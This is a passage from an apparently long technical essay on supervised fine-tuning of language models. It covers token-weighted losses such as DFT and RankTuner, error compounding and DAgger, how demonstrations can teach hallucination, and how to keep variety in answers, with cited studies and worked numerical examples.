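As α approaches 0, this becomes the ordinary loss, −ln p. At α = 1 it is 1 − p, which has the same gradient as DFT. The upward push on the reference token is p^α(1 − p), so with a larger α the model learns less from unlikely tokens. They compared the two losses on tasks that the models knew to different degrees, judged partly by the average probability a model gave the training answers beforehand. The puzzles in the last row, built from large letters drawn with keyboard characters, were almost entirely new to the models.

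| Task | Average probability before training | Model | Score with −ln p | Score with 1 − p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.81 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.67 | 36.51 |
| Medicine | about 0.50 | Llama 3.1 8B | 47.23 | 45.89 |
| Letter puzzles | about 0.01 | Qwen2.5-7B | 35.20 | 0.00 |

On the puzzles, the 1 − p loss reduces the gradient from a typical reference token to a hundredth of its usual size, and the model never starts to learn. Its score for similarity to the correct text fell from 44.92 before training to 10.15 after. In mathematics, leaving out all tokens with a probability below 0.2 worked about as well as the new loss, so the advantage there comes mainly from ignoring unlikely tokens.

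Mathematics and letter puzzles differ in many ways besides familiarity, but *Beyond Log Likelihood* also compares models of different sizes on the same task. On mathematics, the advantage of 1 − p grew as the Qwen2.5 models increased from 3 to 32 billion parameters. On general instructions, the ordinary loss was better for a 3-billion-parameter model, and 1 − p was better for a 14-billion-parameter one. These comparisons make it much more likely that the model's prior knowledge matters.

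It can't be the whole explanation, because Diao and colleagues found that DFT did much worse than SFT on mathematics with capable models. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct averaged 66.5% after SFT and 55.3% after DFT. The demonstrations may account for the difference. Diao and colleagues used correct solutions from a much larger model, and SFT on these raised the score on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, from 22.2% to 53.3%. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, SFT on NuminaMath reduced Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the same problems from 6.68% to 2.48%. An unlikely token is worth learning when the demonstrator knows something the model doesn't, but is more often noise when the demonstrator is no better than the model. Neither experiment isolates the quality of the demonstrations, so this explanation is a guess. If it's right, the best weights depend on who wrote the answers.

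There is also a problem with taking the weights from the model while it trains. Tokens that start out likely get large weights, become more likely and get larger weights still, while the others drop out. Wang and colleagues avoid this loop by taking the probabilities from a frozen copy of the original model. They trained Llama 2 7B on 10,000 medical exam questions, using various rules, and averaged accuracy on three test sets:

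| Tokens used for training | Weights from the model in training | Weights from the frozen copy |
|---|---|---|
| More likely half | 27.32 | 30.59 |
| Less likely half | 33.78 | 35.68 |

The untrained model scored 31.40 and ordinary SFT scored 33.37. Training on only the more likely half of the tokens gave a lower score than the untrained model's. DFT's rule, with probabilities from the frozen copy, scored 35.81, almost the same as training on only the less likely half, which is nearly the opposite rule. Better accuracy after weighting is therefore poor evidence that the heavily weighted tokens are the important ones.

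### What a weight leaves unchanged

Li, He and colleagues show that such a weight can shrink or enlarge a correction but never reverse it. Even when the reference token is bad, training either raises its score or skips that position. To get past this limit, they run ordinary SFT, freeze the model's original weights and the change SFT made to them, and then train small gates that multiply the change by different amounts for different tokens and parts of the model. A negative multiplier reverses what SFT learned, and one above 1 amplifies it.

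This method beat DFT by between 1.9 and 6.1 points on mathematics with three models. But the gates train by making the model's predictions more certain, which helps only if the right token is already the most likely. The paper's derivation for a simple case with two possible tokens shows that the effect reverses when the wrong token is more likely.

Weighting also doesn't account for the difference between "adventure" and "musical". A weight multiplies every push at a position by the same number, so it can make a date count for more than a synonym, but it can't make one wrong word count for more than another at the same position. None of the methods described so far addresses this half of the complaint about unequal errors.

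A result from Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design*, makes this easy to see. Suppose the weight w is between 0 and 1. Ordinary SFT has a target of 1 for the reference token and 0 for the rest. A step with the weighted loss is identical to a step of ordinary cross-entropy towards a softer target:

Q_v = w · 1[v = r] + (1 − w) · p_v

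The proof uses the derivative of cross-entropy with respect to a token's score, which is p_v − Q_v for any fixed target Q. Substituting the formula for Q gives w · (p_v − 1[v = r]), which is the ordinary derivative multiplied by the weight.

Model B from the last section gives "fantasy" 0.60, "adventure" 0.01 and "musical" 0.39. DFT sets w to 0.60, which makes the target 0.84 for "fantasy", 0.004 for "adventure" and 0.156 for "musical". The target assigns 0.60 to the demonstrated word and divides the other 0.40 according to the model's existing probabilities, including its mistakes, so "musical" remains 39 times as likely as "adventure".

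Xie and colleagues propose using a second model, the teacher, to help fill in the remainder. If the teacher gave the three words probabilities of 0.699, 0.300 and 0.001, and the remainder came entirely from it, the target for "musical" would drop to 0.0004 and the one for "adventure" would rise to 0.12. This treats the two mistakes differently, but only because a better model supplies the information. They report that a version mixing the teacher's probabilities with those of the model being trained did best in all ten combinations of model and dataset that they tried.

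DFT's target is softer within a single step, but it can rise over later steps. Once the model gives "fantasy" a probability of 0.84, DFT's weight is also 0.84, and the target moves up to 0.97. If "fantasy" is the only reference token ever seen in that position, the target keeps moving towards 1.

DFT has a more serious side effect when there are several demonstrators. If 70% of people write "fantasy" and 30% write "adventure", cross-entropy is lowest for a model that copies those proportions. DFT instead follows the gradient of 1 − p, which averages 0.42 for the exact copy and only 0.30 for a model that always writes "fantasy". The complaint about unequal errors didn't apply to an exact copy because it was optimal, and under DFT it no longer is. Entropy weights keep it optimal, because the weight at a given prefix is the same whichever word the demonstrator chose, so the pushes toward the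 two words still balance at 70% and 30%.

### Probability and entropy as substitutes for harm

A confidently wrong dose shows how far these weights can be from measuring harm. Suppose the model gives a false figure a probability of 0.99 and the correct one 0.01:

| Method | Weight on the correct dose | Upward push |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 1 | 0.99 |
| DFT | 0.01 | 0.0099 |
| EAFT | 0.019 | 0.018 |
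| RankTuner | 1.29 | 1.27 |
| Group-Balanced SFT | 6.7 | 6.6 |

The last row assumes that doses make up 5% of the training tokens and get a third of the weight, as the legal answers did. CFT has no row because it uses only questions that the model already answers correctly, which would exclude any such example.

DFT and EAFT treat strong disagreement between the model and a demonstration as a sign of a problem with the demonstration, and they nearly eliminate the resulting correction. That may be reasonable when the disagreement is about wording, but neither method can distinguish this from a case where the model has a fact wrong, which is the error a patient would most want corrected.

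RankTuner, introduced in *Probability-Entropy Calibration* (Yu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), uses the same information as EAFT to do the opposite. It ranks all tokens by probability and compares the reference token's rank with the rank expected of a token sampled from the model. It gives a surprising token extra weight where the model was confident, and little or none where many words would have fit. Both methods have favourable benchmark results, although they emphasise different low-probability tokens.

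Yu and colleagues illustrate the weakness of simpler rules with an answer that begins "The answer is, umm essentially". Entropy is high at "umm", so an entropy rule emphasises a filler word. "Essentially" has a low probability because "basically" or "roughly" would fit equally well, so a rule that emphasises unlikely tokens will over-correct it. In a test with noise inserted into the text, an entropy rule placed 55% of the noise tokens in the top tenth of its ranking, compared with 40% for a probability rule and 26% for RankTuner.

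Combining the two signals thus helps filter out noise, but it doesn't measure the consequences of an error. A model can be equally sure of a film's release year and a drug's maximum dose, and be wrong about both. Distinguishing these errors requires a method that uses outside information, such as a check of the final answer or a decision about which parts of a text matter.

### Results outside mathematics and code

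Most of the large gains come from mathematics, where a program can check the answer and where models have had a lot of relevant pretraining. Elsewhere the results are mixed. On a medical exam, CFT raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 46.4% to 49.8% when Ruan and colleagues trained all the model's weights, but by only 0.9 points when they trained a small add-on.

Although the two losses nearly tied on medicine in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, their results also differed widely between tests. With Llama 3.1 8B, switching from the ordinary loss to 1 − p raised one score from 32.05 to 44.87 and lowered another from 52.27 to 42.21. The ordinary loss consistently did better in low-resource languages. The clearest success outside mathematics is in housing law, and it too came from weighting tokens by their labelled kind. DFT left Qwen with an AUC of 0.529 on the housing law task, lower than before training.

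Conversation and general instructions have had less attention. In *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2025) trained five models on three general datasets, with one weight for all prompt tokens and another for all answer tokens. They tested 35 combinations of these weights for each model and dataset, on benchmarks that included open-ended chat. The usual choice, which gives prompt tokens zero weight and answer tokens full weight, never had the best average score, and the best combination beat it by 6.55% on average.

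That figure is probably too high, because Chatterjee and colleagues chose the best of the 35 on the same benchmarks they used to report the gain. The improvement was also under 3% in nine of the fifteen cases. Since every token in an answer had the same weight, the experiment didn't test whether giving false statements more weight than awkward phrases improves a chat model.

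## When the model is not in the demonstrator's position

Imitation can fail even when every demonstration is good, because the model and the demonstrator are in different positions. Under teacher forcing, the model is trained to continue the demonstrator's text, but in use it continues its own, including any errors. The demonstrator also has different information from the model and may state facts that the model never learned.

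### A small error rate over a long answer

Suppose a model has the same probability e of making an error at every token, regardless of the earlier tokens. The chance that it writes T tokens without an error is (1 − e)^T. If e is 0.001, this is 37% for 1,000 tokens and about 1 in 22,000 for 10,000 tokens. The model would need an error rate of about 1 in 95,000 tokens to have a 90% chance of writing 10,000 tokens without an error.

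Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used this argument in a 2024 interview with Lex Fridman to claim that language models are doomed. Sawtell-Rickson's *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (2025) recounts that LeCun himself called the independence of errors a strong assumption. Fridman asked whether training might instead pull a model back towards the truth. Miranda's *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026) points to a second assumption, that the model can never recover from an error. Miranda accepts the algebra but questions whether it describes trained systems that work with a verifier.

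Errors accumulate much less if the model can recover from them. Suppose the model still goes wrong with probability 0.001 at each token but, once off track, recovers with probability 0.05 at each token. In the long run it is off track for 0.001/(0.001 + 0.05) of the time, or about 2%. The thousandth token then has a 98% chance of being on track, although 63% of answers of that length contain an error somewhere. Models that write out long reasoning usually do better at mathematics than models that answer at once, which is hard to explain if every extra token carries a fixed risk of ruining the answer.

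How much an error matters also depends on the task. One false entry in a list of unrelated facts leaves the others intact, but a false line in a proof can invalidate everything after it. Majumdar (2026) makes a similar point formally in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, where reliability falls during generation at a rate that depends on the correlations between output tokens.

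The formula also leaves out the effect of teacher forcing. In the formula, the model is as likely to make an error after a mistake as before one, so a 1,000-token answer contains one error on average and a 2,000-token answer contains two. Researchers in robotics worried that one mistake makes the next more likely.

### Why errors can grow with the square of the length

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, considered a learner that copies an expert over T steps, with a loss between 0 and 1 at each step. If the learner disagrees with the expert at rate ε in the situations the expert encounters, its expected total loss can exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε.

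The learner's chance of making at least one mistake in T steps is at most Tε. After a mistake, it may be somewhere the expert never went. The error rate ε doesn't measure how well the learner does there, so in the worst case it incurs the maximum loss at every remaining step, for up to T steps. Multiplying Tε by T gives the bound.

The next table compares this worst case with independent errors, for an error rate of 0.001.

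| Length | Chance of no error | Expected wrong tokens if errors are independent | Expected wrong tokens if the first error spoils the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| 200 | 82% | 0.2 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 37% | 1.0 | 368 |

In the last column, doubling the answer's length from 100 to 200 tokens almost quadruples the number of wrong tokens. The growth is slower at 1,000 tokens because the number of wrong tokens can't exceed the length of the answer.

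Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that some tasks do behave this badly. They cite a formula by Kääriäinen for a sequence in which each output depends on the one before. The formula matches a process in which one slip makes every later output wrong until another slip reverses it. With an error rate of 0.001 and 1,000 outputs, it gives 284 expected mistakes.

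### Asking the demonstrator about the model's own mistakes

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". In its simplest form, it works as follows:

1. Train a model on the expert's own runs.
2. Let the model act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those situations.
4. Add the expert's answers to all the earlier data, train a new model on the whole collection and return to step 2.

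One test of DAgger used Super Tux Kart, a racing game, with a track that floats in space. A person demonstrated the steering. With ordinary imitation, training on more of the person's laps didn't reduce the number of falls, because most of the laps were alike and didn't show how to recover from a mistake. After 15 rounds of DAgger, with about 1,000 new data points in each, the model never fell off. With an earlier method from Ross and Bagnell, it still fell about twice a lap after 20 rounds.

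In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from some distance away. The ordinary imitator often got stuck against an obstacle because it had never seen an example of how to get out. Models trained with DAgger and similar methods also got stuck, but the expert supplied the right action for that position, and they learned to free themselves.

DAgger's guarantee replaces T²ε with uTε. Here ε is the error rate in situations the learner gets into, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When a driver can easily steer back to the middle of the road, u is small and the total loss grows only in proportion to T. When one wrong turn takes the car over a cliff, u may be as large as T, and DAgger's guarantee is no better than ordinary imitation's.

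Applying DAgger to a chatbot would mean showing contractors its half-written answers and asking what should come next. If the model has just written "The company started in 1978", the contractor can't delete the date, but could continue with "Actually, it was 1987". This teaches the model to correct itself. But contractors would have to write new demonstrations after every round of training, because the improved model makes different mistakes. It is much cheaper to have a stronger model write them.

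Shen and colleagues argue that SFT still needs something of this kind. In ordinary demonstrations, everything before the next token is correct, so the model learns to treat the preceding text as correct and to build on its own mistakes. They propose giving more weight to tokens that help a solution recover from an error. They cite a 2025 method that trains models on their own predictions, but they don't measure how much harm comes from the mismatch between the demonstrations and the model's own output.

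### When length stops mattering

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that imitation doesn't always get worse with length. Consider a deterministic expert, one who always acts in the same way in the same situation. If training minimises the cross-entropy loss and the set of candidate models includes a perfect copy of the expert, then with probability at least 1 − δ

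shortfall in reward ≤ 8R · ln(2M/δ)/n

where R is now the largest total reward that an answer can earn, and M and n are the numbers of candidates and demonstrations, as before. With a million candidates, δ = 0.01, R = 1 and 10,000 demonstrations, the shortfall is at most 0.015, whether the answers have ten tokens or ten thousand.

The length T can still come in through M or R. A transformer, the usual design for a language model, uses the same weights at every position, so the number of candidates need not increase with length. With separate weights for each position, ln M would grow in proportion to T. And R stays fixed only if the whole answer receives one score on a fixed scale. If every token can earn a point, R equals T. The bound therefore grows as follows:

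| | One score for the whole answer | Up to one point per token |
|---|---|---|
| Same weights at every position | not at all | as T |
| Separate weights at each position | as T | as T² |

The proof uses the first token at which the model and the expert disagree. Their text is identical before that token, so the chance that an answer contains a disagreement is the same whether the expert writes and the model predicts each token, as in training, or the model writes and the expert checks each token. Errors on the expert's prefixes therefore predict errors in use, as long as one counts answers with any disagreement rather than averaging over tokens.

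This doesn't contradict Ross and Bagnell, whose bound takes the error rate ε as given. Foster and colleagues ask which error rates can remain after training. Suppose a candidate gives every correct token a probability of 0.999. It gives a 1,000-token demonstration a probability of 0.37, and a set of 20 such demonstrations a probability of about 2 in a billion. A perfect copy gives the same set a probability of 1. If a perfect copy is available, cross-entropy strongly favours it after only a few demonstrations, and the difference grows with the length of the demonstrations.

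Foster and colleagues tested the prediction by training networks to copy other networks of the same design, so that a perfect copy was possible. For a simulated walker and an Atari game, the shortfall hardly changed as the length increased from 50 to 500 steps, and in the Atari game it fell slightly. But the shortfall did increase with length on a task closer to language, in which a small transformer had to close a series of nested brackets in the right order. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the task itself becoming harder, since the expert's weights also grew as the strings got longer. That explanation is plausible, but the size of the weights is only a rough measure of how hard a network is to copy.

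Human demonstrators are not deterministic, and different people answer the same prompt differently. For such experts, the main term in the bound is proportional to

√(σ² · ln(M/δ)/n)

where σ² measures how much the expert's own variation affects the reward. With one score for the whole answer, the bound still doesn't grow with length. But it shrinks more slowly as data accumulates, so that halving the shortfall takes four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. If every token can earn a point, the number of demonstrations needed can grow as T², compared with T for a deterministic expert. Asking the expert more questions, as DAgger does, can't remove this growth in the worst case. The variation does no harm if all the expert's choices are equally good, as with "started" and "began", because σ² is then zero.

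DAgger can help for a different reason, which is that an expert's opening may be hard to copy even when a bad opening is easy to repair. Foster and colleagues construct a two-step task like this. DAgger learns the repair from a few examples without learning the expert's opening, while ordinary imitation may need an enormous number of demonstrations.

### When no candidate can copy the demonstrator

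All these bounds assume that the model can copy the demonstrator perfectly. Rohatgi and colleagues examined cases where it can't, such as when a small model learns from a much larger one, and found that length matters again.

Suppose the demonstrator gives one fixed 1,000-token answer to each prompt, and training selects one of two models. Model X copies the demonstrator perfectly on all but 1 prompt in 10,000, where it gives each correct token probability 0.1. Model Y gives the correct answer on each prompt with probability 0.82.

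| | Answers that differ from the demonstrator's | Average loss per 1,000-token answer | Average loss per 10-token answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 0.01% | 0.230 | 0.002 |
| Model Y | 18% | 0.198 | 0.198 |

For long answers, model Y has lower cross-entropy, although it goes wrong 1,800 times as often as model X. Model X's rare failure adds 2.3 nats for every token, so its loss grows with the length of the answer, even though a failed answer is no worse for being longer. With 10-token answers, model X has much lower cross-entropy.

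Let D be the Hellinger distance between the demonstrators and the best available model, and let T be the number of tokens in an answer. Cross-entropy can select a model whose distance from the demonstrators is roughly D√T. For 1,000 tokens, a distance of 0.01 could become about 0.3, which makes the guarantee about answer quality nearly useless. This is a worst case, and doesn't mean that real training usually selects so badly.

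Rohatgi and colleagues also asked whether a better loss would solve the problem. They proved that any method that works token by token can have the same kind of growth. However, their proof uses models with separate weights at each position, and the best of these has a squared distance from the expert of only 2^−T. For 20 tokens that is less than one in a million, so multiplying it by 20 does no practical harm. A method that compares candidates on whole answers avoids the growth, but it takes too much computation to use. They also showed that, assuming a standard conjecture in cryptography, no efficient algorithm can do much better than token-by-token training, even for a much simpler family of models.

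Whether errors compound depends on how closely the model can match its demonstrators. Shen and colleagues cite Foster and colleagues to support the claim that errors grow faster than length, but Foster and colleagues' main result is a set of conditions under which they don't.

### Facts that the demonstrator knew and the model didn't

A model can fail to copy a demonstrator perfectly because the demonstrator has information the model lacks. The Super Mario expert could read the game's internal state, while the imitator saw only features of the image. A contractor with a search engine has a similar advantage over a language model.

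John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in a 2023 talk that this difference teaches models to make things up. When a demonstrator states a fact that the model hasn't learned, the model is trained to answer whether or not it has grounds to. If the demonstrator instead writes "I don't know" in reply to a question the model could have answered, the model is trained to withhold answers it could give.

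The loss function shows why true demonstrations can have this effect. Suppose that many training questions ask when an obscure company was founded, and the demonstrators have looked up every date. Asked about a new company, the model can only narrow the date down to a range of 50 years. Here are two ways it could distribute its probability:

| | Each of the 50 years | "I don't know" | Loss in nats |
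|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess | 0.02 | 0 | 3.91 |
| Admit ignorance half the time | 0.01 | 0.50 | 4.61 |

Guessing has a lower loss than admitting ignorance, because no demonstrator ever admitted it. When the model samples an answer, it states the wrong year 98% of the time, in the same confident words the demonstrators used. The model's distribution over years is well calibrated, but the reader sees only the sampled year.

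More demonstrations of the same kind may not help. A model can learn from a few examples to answer date questions with a year, but it has to learn each date separately because dates are arbitrary. Contractors can't easily avoid the problem either, because they can't see what a particular model knows. An answer that is safe for a large model to imitate may teach a smaller one to guess.

Gekhman and colleagues tested Schulman's concern in 2024. They sorted factual questions by whether a model already knew the answers, and varied the share of unknown ones in its fine-tuning data. The model learned the unknown facts more slowly than examples consistent with its existing knowledge. As it learned them, it gave more wrong answers to questions about facts it had known before. Stopping training early reduced these errors, because the model had not yet fitted most of the unknown examples. The results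 support Schulman's concern, although the study used short factual questions, whereas most demonstrations contain open-ended answers.

Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, studied longer answers. They compared full fine-tuning, which changes all of a model's weights, with LoRA, which trains only a small add-on. GPT-4 scored the answers on qualities such as factual accuracy and helpfulness, and human experts also evaluated them. Llama 2 models trained with LoRA on 1,000 examples scored higher on accuracy and helpfulness than the same models after full fine-tuning on 326,000. On medical questions, a LoRA model trained on general examples beat one fully fine-tuned on 52,000 medical examples. However, a language model had written the medical examples, so mistakes in them may explain part of that result.

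To see where the difference came from, Ghosh and colleagues fed each fine-tuned model's answers back into the original model, token by token. The LoRA models mostly chose the tokens the original would have chosen, except for words that set the style or began a sentence. Full fine-tuning changed token choices throughout the answers. When the fully fine-tuned model produced a word that the original would have ranked low, that word appeared in the training set 81% of the time. Ghosh and colleagues treat this as evidence that the model misplaces details from training examples on related subjects. The percentage alone is weak evidence, since common words will appear in any large collection of answers.

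They concluded that fine-tuning on the open datasets of the time added no useful knowledge. That is too strong as a general rule, because ordinary SFT taught Qwen some new facts in Heimann and Jacob's housing-law experiment. But that experiment mainly measured whether the model could distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, so it doesn't show how often the model would invent an answer to a question outside the training set.

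Gekhman and colleagues saw damage to existing knowledge that resembles the forgetting Diao and colleagues traced to confident conflicts. Shen and colleagues describe fine-tuning methods from 2025, such as SEAT, that try to preserve a model's awareness of what it doesn't know.

### Copying the style of a stronger model

The same mismatch arises when the demonstrator is a stronger model. In 2023, many developers hoped to match ChatGPT cheaply by fine-tuning open models on its answers. Gudibande and colleagues tested this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. Crowd workers often rated the fine-tuned models' answers as highly as ChatGPT's, but targeted tests showed little or no improvement on tasks that the imitation data didn't cover well. The models had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style without becoming as accurate.

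Ghosh and colleagues describe how imitating a style can lead directly to false statements. A model trained on long, detailed demonstrations learns to write answers like them. This works well when the model has enough information about the subject, but otherwise it may begin with a correct answer and then invent details to reach the expected length. In the examples they compared, a model trained on a simplified version of the same dataset didn't add the invented details. The length and detail of a demonstration can therefore lead a model to make false statements even if every sentence in the demonstration is true.

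Since then, imitation has clearly transferred ability in mathematics. Diao and colleagues got a large gain on AIME 2024 by training a model on a bigger model's solutions. Each AIME problem has a definite numerical answer, so a change of style alone is very unlikely to explain the gain.

One likely reason the results differ is that ChatGPT's answers in 2023 often stated a conclusion without showing how to reach it, while a worked solution breaks the problem into steps. The student can already carry out many of those steps and can reuse the method on other problems. By contrast, a model that hasn't learned a founding date can't work it out from other dates. The two experiments also used different base models and amounts of data, so they don't establish that the worked steps made the difference.

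## Tasks with many right answers

An AIME problem has one correct answer, but the request on Yang's slide, "Write me a story about a dog and her pet grasshopper", has an enormous number of good ones. A training set will usually contain at most one of them. Suppose a contractor's story opens with a dog called Biscuit finding the grasshopper in her water bowl. Training with cross-entropy makes that opening the target and lowers the probability of every other opening, including equally good ones.

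Much of what the story teaches is still useful, such as writing in prose, keeping to a few hundred words, including both animals and having an ending. Other people's stories share these features, so training reinforces them, but another contractor is unlikely to write about Biscuit. Problems arise when the model also learns such accidental details. Amin, Yin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Escaping the Mode Lottery* that the one kind of answer a training set shows is often just the most common or the easiest to generate. Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026) write in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* that, on small datasets, cross-entropy encourages the model to concentrate on the few answers it has seen and ignore other plausible ones.

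### Three meanings of "no right answer"

Sometimes a task has many right answers only because many answers are equally good, and nobody disputes their quality. For example, many different functions correctly sort a list, and a program can test any of them. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) built 22 tasks in which code can check whether an output is valid, and counted how many different valid outputs a model produced in 100 attempts.

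In other cases there are several good answers, and readers rank them differently. One parent wants a funny story about the grasshopper, and another wants one in which it dies and the dog has to cope. Readers disagree even about summaries of Reddit posts. When researchers on Stiennon and colleagues' project judged which of two summaries was better, they agreed with one another 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Some of those disagreements must have come from near-ties or mistakes rather than differences of taste. Knowing whose taste matters helps, and Sorensen and colleagues train on series of answers from the same person so that earlier answers help to predict later ones.

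"Many right answers" can also mean that people have no agreed standard of quality. In *OpenMEVA*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2021) asked crowd workers to rate machine-written stories from 1 to 5. They considered overall quality too abstract to rate directly, so they told workers to deduct points for repetitive plots, unrelated events, conflicting logic and chaotic scenes. They also rejected an assignment if the worker gave the human-written story less than four points or a deliberately damaged one more than two. That removed 39% of assignments for five-sentence stories and 75% for longer ones. In the remaining assignments, workers agreed moderately well, but they were applying a standard for finding faults, and a story with none of these faults can still be dull.

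More demonstrations can help when many answers are equally good. They help less when readers disagree about which answers are good, because a blend of everyone's preferences may suit nobody. Without an agreed standard, whoever collects demonstrations or scores answers for RL has to choose one.

### Five good openings and some nonsense

A simple case shows how variety affects the loss. Suppose people begin the story in one of five good ways, each 20% of the time. The "varied" model in this table uses the five openings equally often but writes nonsense 10% of the time. The "narrow" model nearly always writes the same good opening.

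| | Probability of each opening | Nonsense | Average loss in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect copy | 0.20 for all five | 0 | 1.609 |
| Varied model | 0.18 for all five | 0.10 | 1.715 |
| Narrow model | 0.96 for one, 0.01 for each other | 0 | 3.692 |

The perfect copy's loss, ln 5, is the lowest possible. Everything the narrow model writes is good, but its loss is more than twice the varied model's. The varied model could write nonsense 87% of the time and still have a lower loss than the narrow one.

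This happens because the loss is an average over what people write. Four times out of five, the demonstrator uses an opening to which the narrow model gave a probability of 0.01, and the loss on each of those is 4.605 nats. No demonstration contains the nonsense, so it raises the varied model's loss only by taking probability away from the good openings, which adds 0.105 nats.

The KL divergence can also average over what the model writes. With q for people's probabilities and p for the model's, as before, the two directions are

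KL(q‖p) = Σ q ln(q/p)

KL(p‖q) = Σ p ln(p/q)

Minimising cross-entropy minimises KL(q‖p), which is 0.105 for the varied model and 2.083 for the narrow one. In the reversed direction, the narrow model scores

0.96 · ln(0.96/0.20) + 4 · 0.01 · ln(0.01/0.20) = 1.386

The varied model's score is infinite because it gives a probability of 0.10 to something people never write. KL(q‖p) is large when the model leaves out things people write, and KL(p‖q) is large when the model writes things people don't.

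The score is infinite only if people never write nonsense. If they wrote it once in a thousand times, the varied model would score 0.37 and again beat the narrow one. The narrow model scores better only if people write such nonsense less than about once in 27 million times. Narrowness therefore worsens the score in both directions, but much less when the average is over the model's own text.

In *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015) show a similar trade-off with continuous data. They fitted a single bell-shaped distribution to data that came from several. Minimising KL(q‖p) gave a broad curve that covered all the data but put a lot of probability where there was no data. Minimising either of two other measures of distance gave a curve that fitted one part of the data well and missed the rest. If the model can match the data's distribution exactly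 and there is enough data, all three methods give the same result.

Which failure is worse depends on the use. A parent who wants one story would prefer the narrow model, but a publisher who wants 100 story ideas would find it nearly useless. Nonsense may also be easier to remove afterwards. If the varied model's nonsense is spread over 1,000 different openings, each with a probability of 0.0001, sampling at a temperature of 0.5 reduces nonsense from 10% of the output to less than 0.01%. If the nonsense is always the same, it falls only to about 6%.

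Demonstrations alone aren't enough to train a model with the reversed divergence. Developers would need to know how likely a person is to write whatever the model has just written, but a demonstration shows only what one person wrote. They need another way to score the model's own text, which is the role of the reward in RL.

### Learning the spread from many demonstrations

Defenders of imitation can reply that it doesn't need a single right answer. Over many demonstrations, the pushes towards different openings balance when the model uses each opening as often as people do, as they did for "fantasy" and "adventure".

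Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, turn this reply into a guarantee. They measure variety by the collision probability C, which is the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are identical. For people choosing among the five openings, C is 0.20. For the narrow model it is 0.92. They prove that

|C(p) − C(q)| ≤ √KL(q‖p)

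so a model with a low enough loss must be about as varied as the people it copies. The bound also holds if C measures the average similarity of two answers on a scale from 0 to 1, which makes more sense for long texts that never match exactly.

The guarantee is weak unless the copy is very close. For the varied model, the bound is 0.32 and the real gap is at most 0.04. For the narrow model, the bound is 1.44, which rules out nothing, since two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.05 requires a divergence below 0.0025 nats for the whole answer. For a 300-token story, that is less than 0.00001 nats per token, which no real training run is likely to achieve.

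The experiments are more encouraging. Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four small models on real people's answers to three large opinion surveys. Each prompt described a demographic group and asked a multiple-choice question. Before fine-tuning, two answers from the same model typically matched 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as the answers of two people from the group, for three of the models. After fine-tuning on more than about 3,000 examples, all four models were typically within 10% of the human rate on every survey.

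They also fine-tuned the models on people's accepted solutions to programming problems and compared the structure of the programs. Before fine-tuning, two of the models wrote less varied programs than the human programmers did, and two wrote more varied ones. All four moved towards the human level, so SFT doesn't always reduce variety.

### Enough answers to similar prompts

Surveys are an unusually good case for imitation because thousands of people answer exactly the same question and choose from a short list. Even so, training on a small dataset can make a model's answers less like people's. Qwen3.5-2B started closest to the human level of variety, but its answers became much less varied early in training on all three surveys. On one survey, its answers matched each other 2.2 times as often as people's did, though it later recovered.

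Amin and colleagues work out when a developer should pay for several answers to each prompt instead of more prompts. With N prompts and K answers to each, the variance of the measured loss of a fixed model is

V_prompts/N + V_answers/(N · K)

where V_prompts measures how much the average loss differs between prompts, and V_answers how much the loss differs between answers to the same prompt. More answers reduce only the second term. On a fixed budget, the variance is lowest when

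K = √( (V_answers/V_prompts) · (cost of a prompt/cost of an answer) )

If the two variances are equal and a prompt costs 25 times as much as an answer, five answers per prompt is best. The variance is then 31% lower than with one answer per prompt. Collecting 25 answers per prompt is no better than collecting one, because the budget then covers too few prompts. If prompts and answers cost the same, one answer per prompt is best.

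The extra answers also have to represent the full range of right answers. If a developer generates many candidates and keeps only those with the highest scores, they may all be of one type. Amin and colleagues recommend keeping a random selection when the aim is to learn the spread of answers.

Different prompts can partly substitute for repeated ones. Amin and colleagues give the example of "how hot is the weather today?" and "does it feel really warm today?", which in effect collect two answers to one question. A model could likewise learn how stories open from stories about a cat and her beetle or a horse and his snail. Very large collections contain many such near-repeats. The InstructGPT team removed near-duplicate prompts and may have lost some of this benefit.

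Sorensen and colleagues designed a form of SFT to teach models the spread of answers. They put many answers to the same description into a single training text, in random order, and computed the ordinary cross-entropy loss on the answers. On new multiple-choice tasks, such as predicting a person's survey answers, their models had a lower loss than the pretrained models in 14 of 15 comparisons. On free text, the two mostly tied. The pretrained models were a strong baseline, because the usual instruction training made the loss worse on most of these tasks. Still, the evidence that models learned a spread is stronger for short answers than for anything like a story.

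### Few enough passes

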